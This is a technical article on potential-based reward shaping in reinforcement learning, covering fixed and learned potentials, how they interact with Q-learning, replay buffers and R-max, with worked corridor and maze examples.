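# Reward shaping with potentials that the agent updates from its own experience

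## Potentials, shaping rewards and the problem of choosing a potential

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. In reward shaping, the designer adds extra reward to the task's own reward during training to guide the agent and speed up learning. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives each state of the environment a number, called its potential, and the extra reward for a move is the discounted change in potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that extra reward of this form leaves the best behaviour for the task unchanged. Their potential stays fixed throughout training, but in some later methods the agent learns the potential from its own experience and updates it as training continues.

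### Values and how an agent learns them

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with a factor γ for every step of delay:

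G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours short routes (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

Shaping adds to the task's own reward (the task reward) during training, but the task reward alone still measures performance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes this in its definition of shaping.

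The state value V(s) of a policy is the agent's expected return when it starts in s and follows that policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when it starts in s, takes action a and then follows the policy. V∗ and Q∗ are the highest values any policy can reach, and V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s,a) among the actions available in s. An agent that knew Q∗ could act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q∗(s,a) in each state.

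Usually it doesn't know the transition probabilities either, so it has to estimate values from the moves it makes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this one move at a time. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it shifts the estimate for s part of the way towards r plus the discounted estimate for s':

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate. The target on the right contains another estimate, V(s'), and this practice of learning one guess from another goes by the name of bootstrapping. SARSA, an algorithm that takes its name from the sequence s, a, r, s', a', applies the same idea to action values, with a' the action the agent takes next:

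Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Q-learning puts the best-looking next action in its place:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

SARSA therefore estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration, while Q-learning estimates Q∗ even if the agent behaves quite differently from an optimal policy. Q-learning converges to Q∗ when the agent stores its values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers α suitably over time. To keep exploring, many agents use an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest current value.

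### A corridor with one reward

Murphy works through a small example that shows where this gets slow. Three cells lie in a row with an exit at each end. Leaving by the far exit pays 1 and every other move pays 0. With γ = 0.9, the true values of stepping towards the far exit are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, counting from the first cell. The table starts at zero. In the first episode only the last move pays anything, so only the entry for the third cell changes, to 1. The second episode lifts the entry for the second cell to 0.9, and the third episode lifts the first cell's to 0.81. (The learning rate is 1 here, so each update replaces the old entry outright.)

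Three episodes is not many, but suppose the corridor is L steps long, with a wall at the end where the agent starts. The table is full of zeros and the agent breaks ties at random, so it walks randomly and takes L(L + 1) steps on average to reach the exit, which is 110 steps for a corridor of 10 and 10,100 for a corridor of 100. Until it reaches the exit, its updates leave every value at zero. After that, each direct walk to the exit carries the value only one cell further back. Researchers call a reward like this sparse. Finding it and spreading its value back both take longer as the distance grows.

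### The shaping reward

Rewarding the agent for progress is the obvious remedy, but it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states where every move gives a reward of −1 and every move to the right adds a bonus of 3. A step right followed by a step left gives a total reward of +1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

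Potentials close the loophole by charging for the way back. Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

and the agent trains on r + F. In Klassen's example, which has no discounting, the potentials rise in steps of 3, so the move right still earns its bonus but the move left now costs an extra 3. The round trip nets −2, exactly what it would have cost without any shaping.

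The general argument takes one line of algebra. Add up the shaped rewards over n steps, from s₀ to sₙ:

Σ γᵗ[rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗrₜ + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last appears twice with the same power of γ, added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, leaving a shaped return equal to the task return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change Φ(s₀), so every policy's return from a given start drops by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, a property called policy invariance.

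Potential-based shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every policy, not only the optimal one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen points out. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is therefore unchanged, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* observe. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward that isn't potential-based, apart from a positive linear transformation, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP.

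### Where an episode ends

Many tasks do end, and then the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the sum. It depends on where the agent finishes, and therefore on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this term can mislead the agent, using an example with two exits. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward for the last move is 1000γ at the first exit and 100 + 10γ at the second. The agent therefore learns to take the wrong exit for any γ above 10/99, or roughly 0.1.

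Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the final move to zero, but he found that this doesn't help, because the same uneven potentials can occur one step earlier. Setting the potential itself to zero wherever an episode ends does work, because the last move then cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. This also applies when a time limit ends the episode. The state reached at that point has potential zero in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

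Suppose the cells in the three-cell corridor have potentials 1, 2 and 3, and the exits have potential 0. An agent that walks directly to the exit earns shaping rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, then a task reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −3 on leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shaped return is 0.8 + 0.63 − 1.62 = −0.19. Its task return is 0.81, so shaping lowers the return by 1, the potential of the first cell. An agent that steps from the second cell back to the first before carrying on has a task return of 0.656 and a shaped return of −0.344. The difference is again 1, so the detour reduces the agent's return by the same amount with or without shaping.

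When the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, a zero potential at the end of each episode has the drawback that all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes this and uses non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning more.

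### A fixed potential is a starting table

For an agent that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the table's initial values, as Wiewiora proved in 2003 in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He compared two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards in addition to the task reward and starts from some table Q₀. The other receives only the task reward and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both learn from the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

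The quickest way to see it is to define the implied value

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

which adds back the amount that shaping takes off, and so estimates the value of an action under the task reward. Take the Q-learning update with shaping:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Φ(s') is the same for every next action, so it can move inside the maximum, where it turns Q(s',a') into U(s',a'). The terms −Φ(s) and −Q(s,a) combine into −U(s,a). Now add Φ(s) to both sides:

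U(s,a) ← U(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ' U(s',a') − U(s,a)]

The shaping reward cancels out, so U follows ordinary Q-learning on the task reward, starting from Q₀ + Φ. The same substitution works for SARSA, with the value of the agent's actual next action in place of the maximum. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, it also gives a second reason for setting the potential to zero at terminal states. Nothing can follow a terminal state, so its value must be zero, and a non-zero potential there would be a wrong starting value that no update ever corrects.

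Two agents that make equal updates behave the same only if they also choose actions alike. Wiewiora's condition is that the choice in a state depends only on the differences between its action values. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax rules all meet this condition, so adding Φ(s) to every action value in s does not change their choice probabilities. (Softmax makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its value.) A rule that chose actions in proportion to their raw values would not meet this condition.

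The starting-table view shows that potentials can affect how long learning takes, even when they don't change where it ends up. In the corridor with potentials 1, 2 and 3, and Q₀ at zero, an agent that tries both directions from the second cell for the first time gets implied values of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for forward and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for back. It therefore favors the correct direction before it has ever seen the exit. If the potentials are reversed, it favors the wrong direction just as strongly until enough further updates correct the table. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons showing that if the starting values lie below the true optimum, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high reduce this to polynomial time.

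For a table, Wiewiora therefore advises setting the initial values instead of using shaping. He leaves open whether shaping has an additional benefit when the states are continuous and the agent cannot fill in a table. The equivalence between the two also requires a fixed Φ, because the last step of the algebra adds the same Φ(s) to the old entry and the new one, so a potential that changes during learning needs a separate argument.

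### The best potential is the answer itself

If potentials act as starting values, the ideal choice is Φ = V∗. Shaping lowers the optimal value of each state by Φ(s), so every optimal value becomes zero, and Klassen remarks that this would make learning easy. In the corridor, the potentials become 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each step forward earns exactly 0, including the last, where the reward of 1 cancels the potential of the third cell. A step back from the third cell earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and a step back from the second earns −0.171. The agent no longer has to wait for a distant reward, because every mistake brings a negative reward immediately. Trying each action once in each cell is enough to find the best policy, even in a corridor of 100 cells.

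Using V∗ as the potential is circular, because V∗ is what the agent is trying to learn. Someone who already knew V∗ and where each action leads could pick the best action in every state without reinforcement learning. Any practical potential therefore has to be an approximation that comes from another source.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping with potentials chosen by the designer. Their first test was a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, going in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough guess at the number of steps remaining. They also tried half that value. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential combined the number of subgoals already reached with an estimate of the steps needed to complete the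 task. They reported substantial reductions in learning time. According to recitation notes from MIT (2022), the guess need not be precise. For an agent navigating to a goal, it can be enough to know that nearer states are worth more.

On an unfamiliar map, or in a task with no obvious notion of distance, the designer may not know enough to write down a useful potential, and the only available information about V∗ is what the agent learns during training. The alternative is to start with a poor estimate of V∗ and improve it as the agent learns. This avoids the circularity of needing V∗ to learn V∗ only if the estimate becomes useful sooner than the agent's own detailed values do, or if it more quickly spreads what the agent already knows.

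Researchers have obtained such estimates in four ways. The agent can build a simplified model of the task by merging groups of states, then solve that model for its values. It can learn a coarse value function alongside the detailed one, which should fill in faster because it has fewer entries. It can fit the potential to the returns it observed in past episodes. Or, as in bootstrapped reward shaping (BSRS), it can use the value estimate it is already learning, multiplied by a constant, as the potential.

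## What happens when the potential changes during learning

In all four cases, the potential changes while the agent is still learning. Each shaping reward uses the potentials of the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches, and the agent may update the potential between visiting the two. Whether the shaping rewards still cancel depends on which version of the potential the agent uses for each state.

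### Environment steps and revisions

Bahrpeyma uses separate indices for the agent's steps in the environment and the revisions of its potential, because methods connect the two in different ways. An agent with a small table can revise its potential after every step. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) tested BSRS on Atari games with one training update every four steps, so the potential could change no more often than that. An agent can also wait until the end of an episode to revise its potential.

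Write Φₜ for the version the agent holds in state sₜ, after any revision it makes on arriving there. If it makes no revision during a move, Φₜ₊₁ and Φₜ are the same. If it does, there are two natural ways to compute the shaping reward. Chronological pairing takes each potential from the time when the agent was in that state:

Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

Same-version pairing takes both from one version, for instance the one the agent held on leaving:

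Fₜ = γΦₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

The two differ only on moves that include a revision. An agent that revises only between episodes never has to choose.

### Chronological pairing

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that policy invariance survives revisions under chronological pairing. The agent receives γΦ₁(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and pays Φ₁(s₁) on leaving, one step later, when the discount has also reduced it to γΦ₁(s₁). Both amounts come from the same version, so they cancel, and the same happens in every later state. Over n steps this leaves

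Σ γᵗFₜ = γⁿΦₙ(sₙ) − Φ₀(s₀)

The first term disappears under the same conditions as with a fixed potential. From time t onwards, shaping therefore lowers the optimal value of every action in s by the same amount, Φₜ(s). When several agents learn in one environment, the same sum does not change the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

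This argument does not require the potential to converge. Devlin and Kudenko tested the published opinion that an agent cannot converge until its potential has, using a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The reward was −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Every time the agent entered a state, that state got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the range was 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both kinds of shaped agent learned more slowly than an unshaped one, but both learned the 41-step route.

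The test is easier than it sounds because both versions gave Q-learning the shaping rewards of a fixed potential plus a lot of noise. The maze had no discounting, so each shaping reward was one random draw minus another. With draws between 0 and 50 for every state, the average shaping reward is zero on every move. In the second version, if the draws are uniform, the average equals the shaping reward from a fixed potential of half the distance to the goal. Unlike random draws, a learned potential changes in response to what the agent has done. Bahrpeyma disputes that the theorem extends to potentials computed from the learner's own value estimates.

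The cancellation also preserves the optimal policy only if the potential depends on the state alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to learn a potential Φ(s,a) for each state-action pair from an adviser's rewards, and argued that the optimal policy would be preserved if this potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the optimal policy can still change. With chronological pairing, the shaping rewards from time t onwards sum to −Φₜ(s,a), the negative of the current potential, and by then the adviser's rewards have moved that potential away from zero by different amounts for different actions. An agent that picks the action with the largest shaped value can therefore choose the wrong one. The fault went unnoticed in the original experiments because they used only good advice. Behboudian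 and colleagues derived a correction that restores the optimal policy, but in their experiments good advice then no longer sped up learning.

### What same-version pairing leaves over

With same-version pairing the agent receives γᵗΦₜ₋₁(sₜ) for arriving in sₜ and pays γᵗΦₜ(sₜ) for leaving it. If it revised the potential of that state in between, the two don't cancel. Collecting the terms state by state gives

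Σ γᵗFₜ = −Φ₀(s₀) + Σ γᵗ[Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)]

where the sum on the right starts at t = 1.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent revises the potential of s₁ from 0.5 to 0.8 on arriving there. The shaping reward for arriving includes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the shaping reward for leaving subtracts 0.8, or 0.72 after discounting. The two terms leave a remainder of −0.27 instead of cancelling. If the potential had fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the remainder would have been +0.27. Using the newer potentials for both terms of each shaping reward doesn't remove the remainder, which then comes from revisions the agent makes after leaving a state.

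An agent that took another route, through states whose potentials did not change, would have no leftover. If the two routes earn the same task reward, the shaped return is 0.27 higher on the second, solely because of the leftover on the first. When potentials start at zero and grow as the agent learns about rewards ahead, the leftover lowers the shaped return for visiting states whose estimates are rising, which are often the ones worth visiting.

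If the revision at each step changes no potential by more than δ, the leftover is at most δ(γ + γ² + …) = γδ/(1 − γ) in either direction. For δ = 0.001, the return can shift by up to 0.009 when γ = 0.9 and by up to 0.099 when γ = 0.99. If the best policy beats the runner-up by more than twice the bound, the leftover can't change their order. The leftover from later steps shrinks to zero as the revisions do, and less frequent revisions add fewer terms to the sum.

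### What a revision does to the value table

The return adds up a whole future, including revisions the agent has yet to make. A Q-learning agent works one move at a time, and its table tells a simpler story. While the potential stays put, Wiewiora's equivalence applies and the implied value U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) follows ordinary Q-learning on the task reward. At a revision, Q keeps its entries and Φ changes, so

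U(s,a) → U(s,a) + Φnew(s) − Φold(s)

The shift in U(s,a) is the same for every action in s, so it does not affect the agent's choice there. It does affect the update target for any transition into s, because that target includes γ maxₐ U(s,a) and therefore moves by γ times the shift.

The three-cell corridor, again with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, shows how this can help. All values and potentials start at zero, and the agent has not yet found the far exit. The potential of the third cell then rises to 0.8. Both actions there now have an implied value of 0.8, so the agent still has no preference in that cell, and nothing changes in the second cell. The next time the agent steps from the second cell to the third, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and from then on it prefers to go forward in the second cell. A later step from the first cell to the second raises the value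 of going forward in the first cell to 0.648. When the agent leaves by the far exit, it receives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Adding the potential back gives the correct implied value of 1.

No choice of starting values could have produced this sequence. An unshaped agent whose table started from the original potentials, here all zero, would have learned nothing from its first step into the third cell. Devlin and Kudenko use this to show that shaping with a changing potential is not equivalent to initialising the table. After such a step, the two agents' tables differ only in the entry for the action just taken, by the learning rate times γ times the change in potential, which is 0.72 here. That difference can change how the actions rank and lead the agents to choose different ones. They argue that, for a single agent under the usual conditions for convergence, this affects exploration temporarily but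 does not change the final policy.

A revision can also do damage. Suppose the agent has learned the corridor perfectly, so that in the second cell forward has an implied value of 0.9 and back has 0.729. Then a poor estimate raises the potential of the first cell by 0.3, which lifts forward in that cell from 0.81 to 1.11. Forward is still the best action there, so the agent's behavior doesn't change unless it steps back from the second cell. If it does so while exploring, the target is 0.9 × 1.11 = 0.999, and back now looks better than forward in the second cell. The agent returns to the second cell, which lowers forward in the first cell to 0.8991, and then makes one wrong trip back because of the revision. That trip lowers the value of back to 0.809, below 0.9, and the agent goes forward again. With a larger error or a smaller learning rate, the detour would last longer, and if such revisions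 kept arriving, the agent might never stop making detours.

For a tabular agent, each revision therefore restarts ordinary Q-learning from a shifted table. If the revisions stop, the last shift only changes the starting values, so U still converges to Q∗ under the usual conditions.

The choice of pairing matters here too, but in the opposite direction. With same-version pairing, every update is an ordinary Q-learning update of U, and the revision comes just before or just after it. Chronological pairing measures the state the agent leaves by the old potential and the state it reaches by the new one. Compared with an ordinary update under the new potential, this adds

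α[Φnew(s) − Φold(s)]

to the entry for the action just taken, and to no other action in s. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a rise of 0.3 in the potential of the state left behind, that action gains 0.03. So chronological pairing keeps the return exact and disturbs individual updates slightly, whereas same-version pairing keeps the updates exact and leaves something over in the return. When a revision touches only the state the agent has just entered, as in Devlin and Kudenko's maze, the extra term is zero unless the agent stayed where it was.

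### Shaping rewards in a replay buffer

Many agents keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. An agent can reuse a transition many times, long after it was recorded, and by then the potential has usually changed. The agent can keep the original shaping reward, recompute both of its potential terms using the current potential, or recompute only one.

Suppose the agent starts in the second cell of the corridor with all potentials at zero. It steps back to the first cell, then returns to the second and raises that cell's potential to 0.3 on arrival. It then walks on to the far exit. After the episode, it raises the second cell's potential again, to 0.5. The table lists the shaping reward for each move under the three treatments. The last two rows give the Q-values the agent reaches if it replays these four transitions until the values stop changing.

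| | Original reward kept | Both terms recomputed | Only the arrival term recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cell to first | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| First cell to second | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second cell to third | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Third cell to far exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted sum over the episode | 0 | −0.5 | 0.162 |
| Learned value of forward in the second cell | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Learned value of back in the second cell | 1.28 | 0.23 | 2.13 |

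The original rewards are calculated by chronological pairing, and they sum to 0 minus the potential of the second cell when the episode began. Bahrpeyma concludes that keeping these rewards preserves the condition for Devlin and Kudenko's theorem and an accurate record of what the agent received. Keeping them does not give the value function a stable target, because a random sample mixes transitions from many versions of the potential and is no longer the trajectory on which the terms cancelled.

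In the example, that is enough to reverse the agent's choice. The buffer holds a backward step recorded before the revision, which carried no penalty, and a return step recorded after it, which had a reward of 0.27. Replay combines them into a loop that gives a net reward on every round, much like the circles in the bicycle example. The loop doesn't exist in the corridor itself, because the agent would now be penalized for leaving the second cell. In practice, an agent keeps adding new transitions and discarding old ones, so the error should fade once the potential settles and the old records are gone.

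Recomputing both terms removes the loop. The value of going forward exceeds that of going back by 0.171, the same margin as without shaping. In Bahrpeyma's terms, the agent is now using the fixed-potential construction of Ng, Harada and Russell with the current version of the potential, and their guarantee holds for that version. The historical rewards are lost, and each revision of the potential creates a new shaped problem with the same optimal policies but different values. With a table, each replayed update is then an ordinary Q-learning update of U, so the changing values do no harm beyond the shifts already described. A neural network has to relearn the difference by gradient steps, which also change its values elsewhere.

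That defence does not cover recomputing only the arrival term. The episode's shaping rewards then add up to 0.162, which matches no version of the potential, and the false loop yields even more reward than before. Bahrpeyma finds that neither the fixed-potential theorem nor the dynamic one applies.

Adamczyk and colleagues recompute both terms. Their code redefines the rewards just before it calculates the update targets, so old transitions always get the current potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, also refresh the shaping rewards in the buffer after each update of the potential. They use a vision-language model, a program that takes in images and text, to judge which of two pictures shows more progress towards the goal, and learn the potential from these judgements. They cite Devlin and Kudenko for policy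 invariance. Bahrpeyma objects that the published description leaves unclear whether both terms change. If they do, the 1999 theorem provides the guarantee for each version of the potential, but if only one does, there is no guarantee.

Müller and Kudenko's results fit the more favourable reading. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to open a door, and they replaced the model with labels whose accuracy they controlled. On average over 20 runs, the agents learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. However, Müller and Kudenko did not compare ways of storing rewards, so the test can't show how much the recomputation contributed.

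Bahrpeyma suggests holding the potential fixed for a stretch of training and emptying or reweighting the buffer at each revision. All three treatments nearly agree within such a stretch, but this approach throws away experience. The agent must also keep the potential frozen through every update in the stretch and refresh its target network, the lagging copy of the value network that supplies next-state values, on the same schedule. Methods that add up several rewards before bootstrapping need another precaution because a single target may span a revision. The agent can either keep each transition's own chronological pair or recompute the whole span under one version, but mixing the two brings back the mismatch.

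Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these options. On-policy methods, which train only on fresh data from the current policy, avoid the problem of old records, but their rewards still change whenever the potential does.

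## Potentials computed from a learned abstract model

An agent can avoid most of the problems with revising a potential by gathering experience first, computing a potential from it once, and keeping that potential fixed. In *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions*, Marthi (2007) did this with an abstract MDP, a smaller decision problem whose states (abstract states) are groups of the agent's own states (ground states).

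### Marthi's abstract MDP

The method takes a state abstraction and a temporal abstraction as given. The state abstraction assigns each ground state to an abstract state, for instance each square of a floor plan to its room. The temporal abstraction combines a series of moves into one larger action, such as "leave by the east door". The agent has to learn where the larger actions lead and what rewards they bring. In *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2010) describe an agent that builds the abstract model in an initial phase of learning. After a set number of episodes, it solves the model exactly and uses the value of each abstract state as the potential of all the ground states in it. Grześ and Kudenko mention no later revision, so the potential changes only once.

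The simplest way to estimate such a model is to count. Suppose the agent has run the larger action o from the abstract state z a total of N times, and run i lasted kᵢ steps and earned the discounted reward gᵢ. Then

R(z,o) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ

P(z'|z,o) = (1/N) Σ γ^kᵢ, summed over the runs that ended in z'

V(z) = maxₒ [R(z,o) + Σ P(z'|z,o) V(z')]

Value iteration solves the last equation by starting from zero everywhere and recomputing the right-hand side until the values stop changing.

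Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent has left a hall by the east door four times. Three times it reached a study, after 2, 3 and 4 steps, and once it reached an empty closet. From the study it has found the exit twice, on its first step and on its third, for a reward of 1 each time. The study is then worth (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905. The discounted chance of reaching the study from the hall is (0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656)/4 = 0.549, so the hall is worth 0.549 × 0.905 = 0.497. Each square takes its room's value as its potential, so after six short runs even squares the agent has never entered have potentials. One-step Q-learning on the same runs could only have changed entries for moves the agent made.

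The guidance is still coarse. A step through the door earns 0.9 × 0.905 − 0.497 = 0.318, but a step from one square of the hall to another earns −0.05 in any direction, so the agent still has to find the door. The counts also depend on where in the hall the agent started and how it moved. Grouping states usually destroys the Markov property, so the abstract state alone no longer determines the probabilities of what comes next. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) therefore warn, in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, that acting directly on an abstract solution can give poor results. When the solution serves only as a potential, its errors slow a Q-learning agent's learning but do not change the best policy.

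The potential changes only once, when it is switched on, so tabular Q-learning still converges. But the agent may count some of its knowledge twice. If it already knows that a state is worth 0.9 and the potential adds another 0.9, the implied value becomes 1.8 and has to come down again. Resetting the Q-table to zeros at the switch avoids this.

Marthi reported significantly faster learning with the shaped rewards. The paper also covers agents with several units that perform different tasks at the same time, where each unit can learn from its own share of the reward. It uses an example to show that dividing the reward well often requires shaping it first.

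### R-max and the need for optimism

Standard learning algorithms can use Marthi's potential without any change. Shaping works differently in R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), where the agent plans every action from an estimated model of the ground states.

An R-max agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action m times in a state, it treats the action as unknown there and assumes that it has the highest possible value, Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the maximum reward and γ is the discount factor. After the m-th try, the action becomes known, and the agent replaces this assumption with the transition frequencies and average reward it has observed, then runs value iteration again. The agent always takes the action with the highest planned value. It never explores at random, because the inflated values of unknown actions lead it to try them.

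With high probability, the number of steps on which an R-max agent acts noticeably worse than optimally is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy. The proof depends on the agent's optimism. If its plan never undervalues an unknown action, then the plan is either close to optimal or leads the agent to try an unknown action, and the number of unknown actions is limited.

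Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, redefined shaping for this setting. The implied value U = Q + Φ shows where a potential can make a difference. For known actions, the same cancellation as in Wiewiora's proof gives

U(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) maxₐ' U(s',a')

where T holds the estimated transition probabilities. This is the plan without shaping. If the planner also added shaping rewards to the imagined outcomes of unknown actions, the potential of s would cancel there too, and shaping would achieve nothing. The planner can instead hold the shaped value of every unknown action at zero, which gives

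U(s,a) = Φ(s)

The potential then replaces the blanket value Rmax/(1 − γ) with an estimate for each state.

That replacement is safe only if it remains optimistic. According to Grześ and Kudenko, Asmuth and colleagues proved that R-max keeps its guarantee if Φ(s) ≥ maxₐ Q∗(s,a) in every state. They call such a potential admissible, a term from search algorithms such as A*, where an admissible estimate never overstates the remaining cost.

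Suppose the near exit of the three-cell corridor gives a reward of 0.5, the far exit still gives 1, and m = 5. From the first cell, walking to the far exit is worth 0.81. If that cell's potential is 0.4 and the agent happens to try the near exit five times first, it then values that exit at 0.5 and the unknown step forward at 0.4. It leaves by the near exit in every later episode and loses 0.31 each time, so no polynomial bound can hold for such an agent. An ε-greedy Q-learner with the same potential would eventually step forward at random and learn that the far exit is worth more, which is why the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell can allow any potential.

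An admissible potential saves time by keeping the agent away from whole regions. With γ = 0.9 and a top reward of 1, plain R-max values every unknown action at 10. An untried action 20 steps down a side passage is then worth 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.2, more than the far exit, so the agent goes there to try it. With a potential of 0.3 in the passage, it would not go. Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to A*, which visits fewer states when its heuristic is more accurate.

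The potential helps less within a state the agent does visit, because all unknown actions there have the same value. In *V-MAX*, Rao and Whiteson blame R-max's poor practical performance on the agent choosing randomly among a state's actions until it has learned their effects with confidence. A potential that depends only on the state leaves that choice random.

### RS-FSA: starting from a world without walls

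The potential for an R-max agent must be high enough everywhere and still informative. In Grześ and Kudenko's algorithm, RS-FSA (reward shaping with the free space assumption), the agent computes this potential from a second model. In that model, every move between neighbouring states is possible and always has its most likely outcome, so a maze has no walls and the agent never slips. The model keeps all the states of the maze, without grouping any, and simplifies only how the agent moves.

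Grześ and Kudenko argue that the values in this model can't be lower than the true ones, because the model ignores every obstacle. This is correct in a maze with a cost for each step, because a slip takes the agent to a neighbouring square that it could also have reached on purpose in the simplified model, and bumping into a wall only wastes a step. It isn't true of every MDP. If an action leads to a dead end 80% of the time and to a prize 20% of the time, and no other action reaches the prize, the simplified model keeps only the dead end and undervalues the state.

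RS-FSA runs as follows.

1. Before the first move, the agent solves the free-space model by value iteration and takes the result as the potential. It then plans its behaviour with R-max and that potential.
2. Every transition it observes goes into both models. In the free-space model, each action starts with a count of 1 for its expected outcome, and observations add to the counts.
3. Whenever an action reaches m tries and becomes known to R-max, the agent solves the revised free-space model again, replaces the potential, and replans.
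4. The first time that k episodes pass without any action becoming known, it tops up the free-space model with imagined successes, recomputes the potential, and replans.

The potential therefore changes many times while the agent learns the ground task. The pairing problem doesn't arise, because the planner recomputes all values with one version of the potential and stores no old shaping rewards. Each revision changes only how attractive the unknown actions look.

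Both models receive the same experience, but the free-space model can help R-max because it uses that experience sooner. R-max ignores an action's results until the m-th try, while the free-space model uses them from the next replanning on. After the agent has hit a wall twice, R-max's estimate for that move has not changed. In the free-space model, ignoring slips, the estimated chance of getting through has already dropped from 1 to 1/3, so the potential of the squares that seemed to lead to a shortcut can fall too.

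### The maze test

Grześ and Kudenko tested the algorithm in a maze where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. Every step gave a reward of −0.01, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and rewards were not discounted. The agent knew the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Grześ and Kudenko set m = 5 and k = 100 and averaged the results over 30 runs of 1,500 episodes each.

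They compared RS-FSA with plain R-max, with R-max using a hand-made potential, and with a version that kept the initial free-space potential throughout. The hand-made potential was

Φ(s) = 1 − 0.01 × d(s)/0.8

where d(s) is the straight-line distance to the goal and the division by 0.8 allows for failed moves.

Plain R-max collected the least reward. The hand-made potential improved on it significantly, and the unrevised free-space potential did equally well, with the two curves overlapping after about 50 episodes. Full RS-FSA collected the most. By the end all four curves ran parallel, so the agents had reached the same performance and differed only in how much reward they had lost earlier. The gaps were wider when Grześ and Kudenko plotted reward against the number of moves instead of episodes. They published the results as curves, without final scores.

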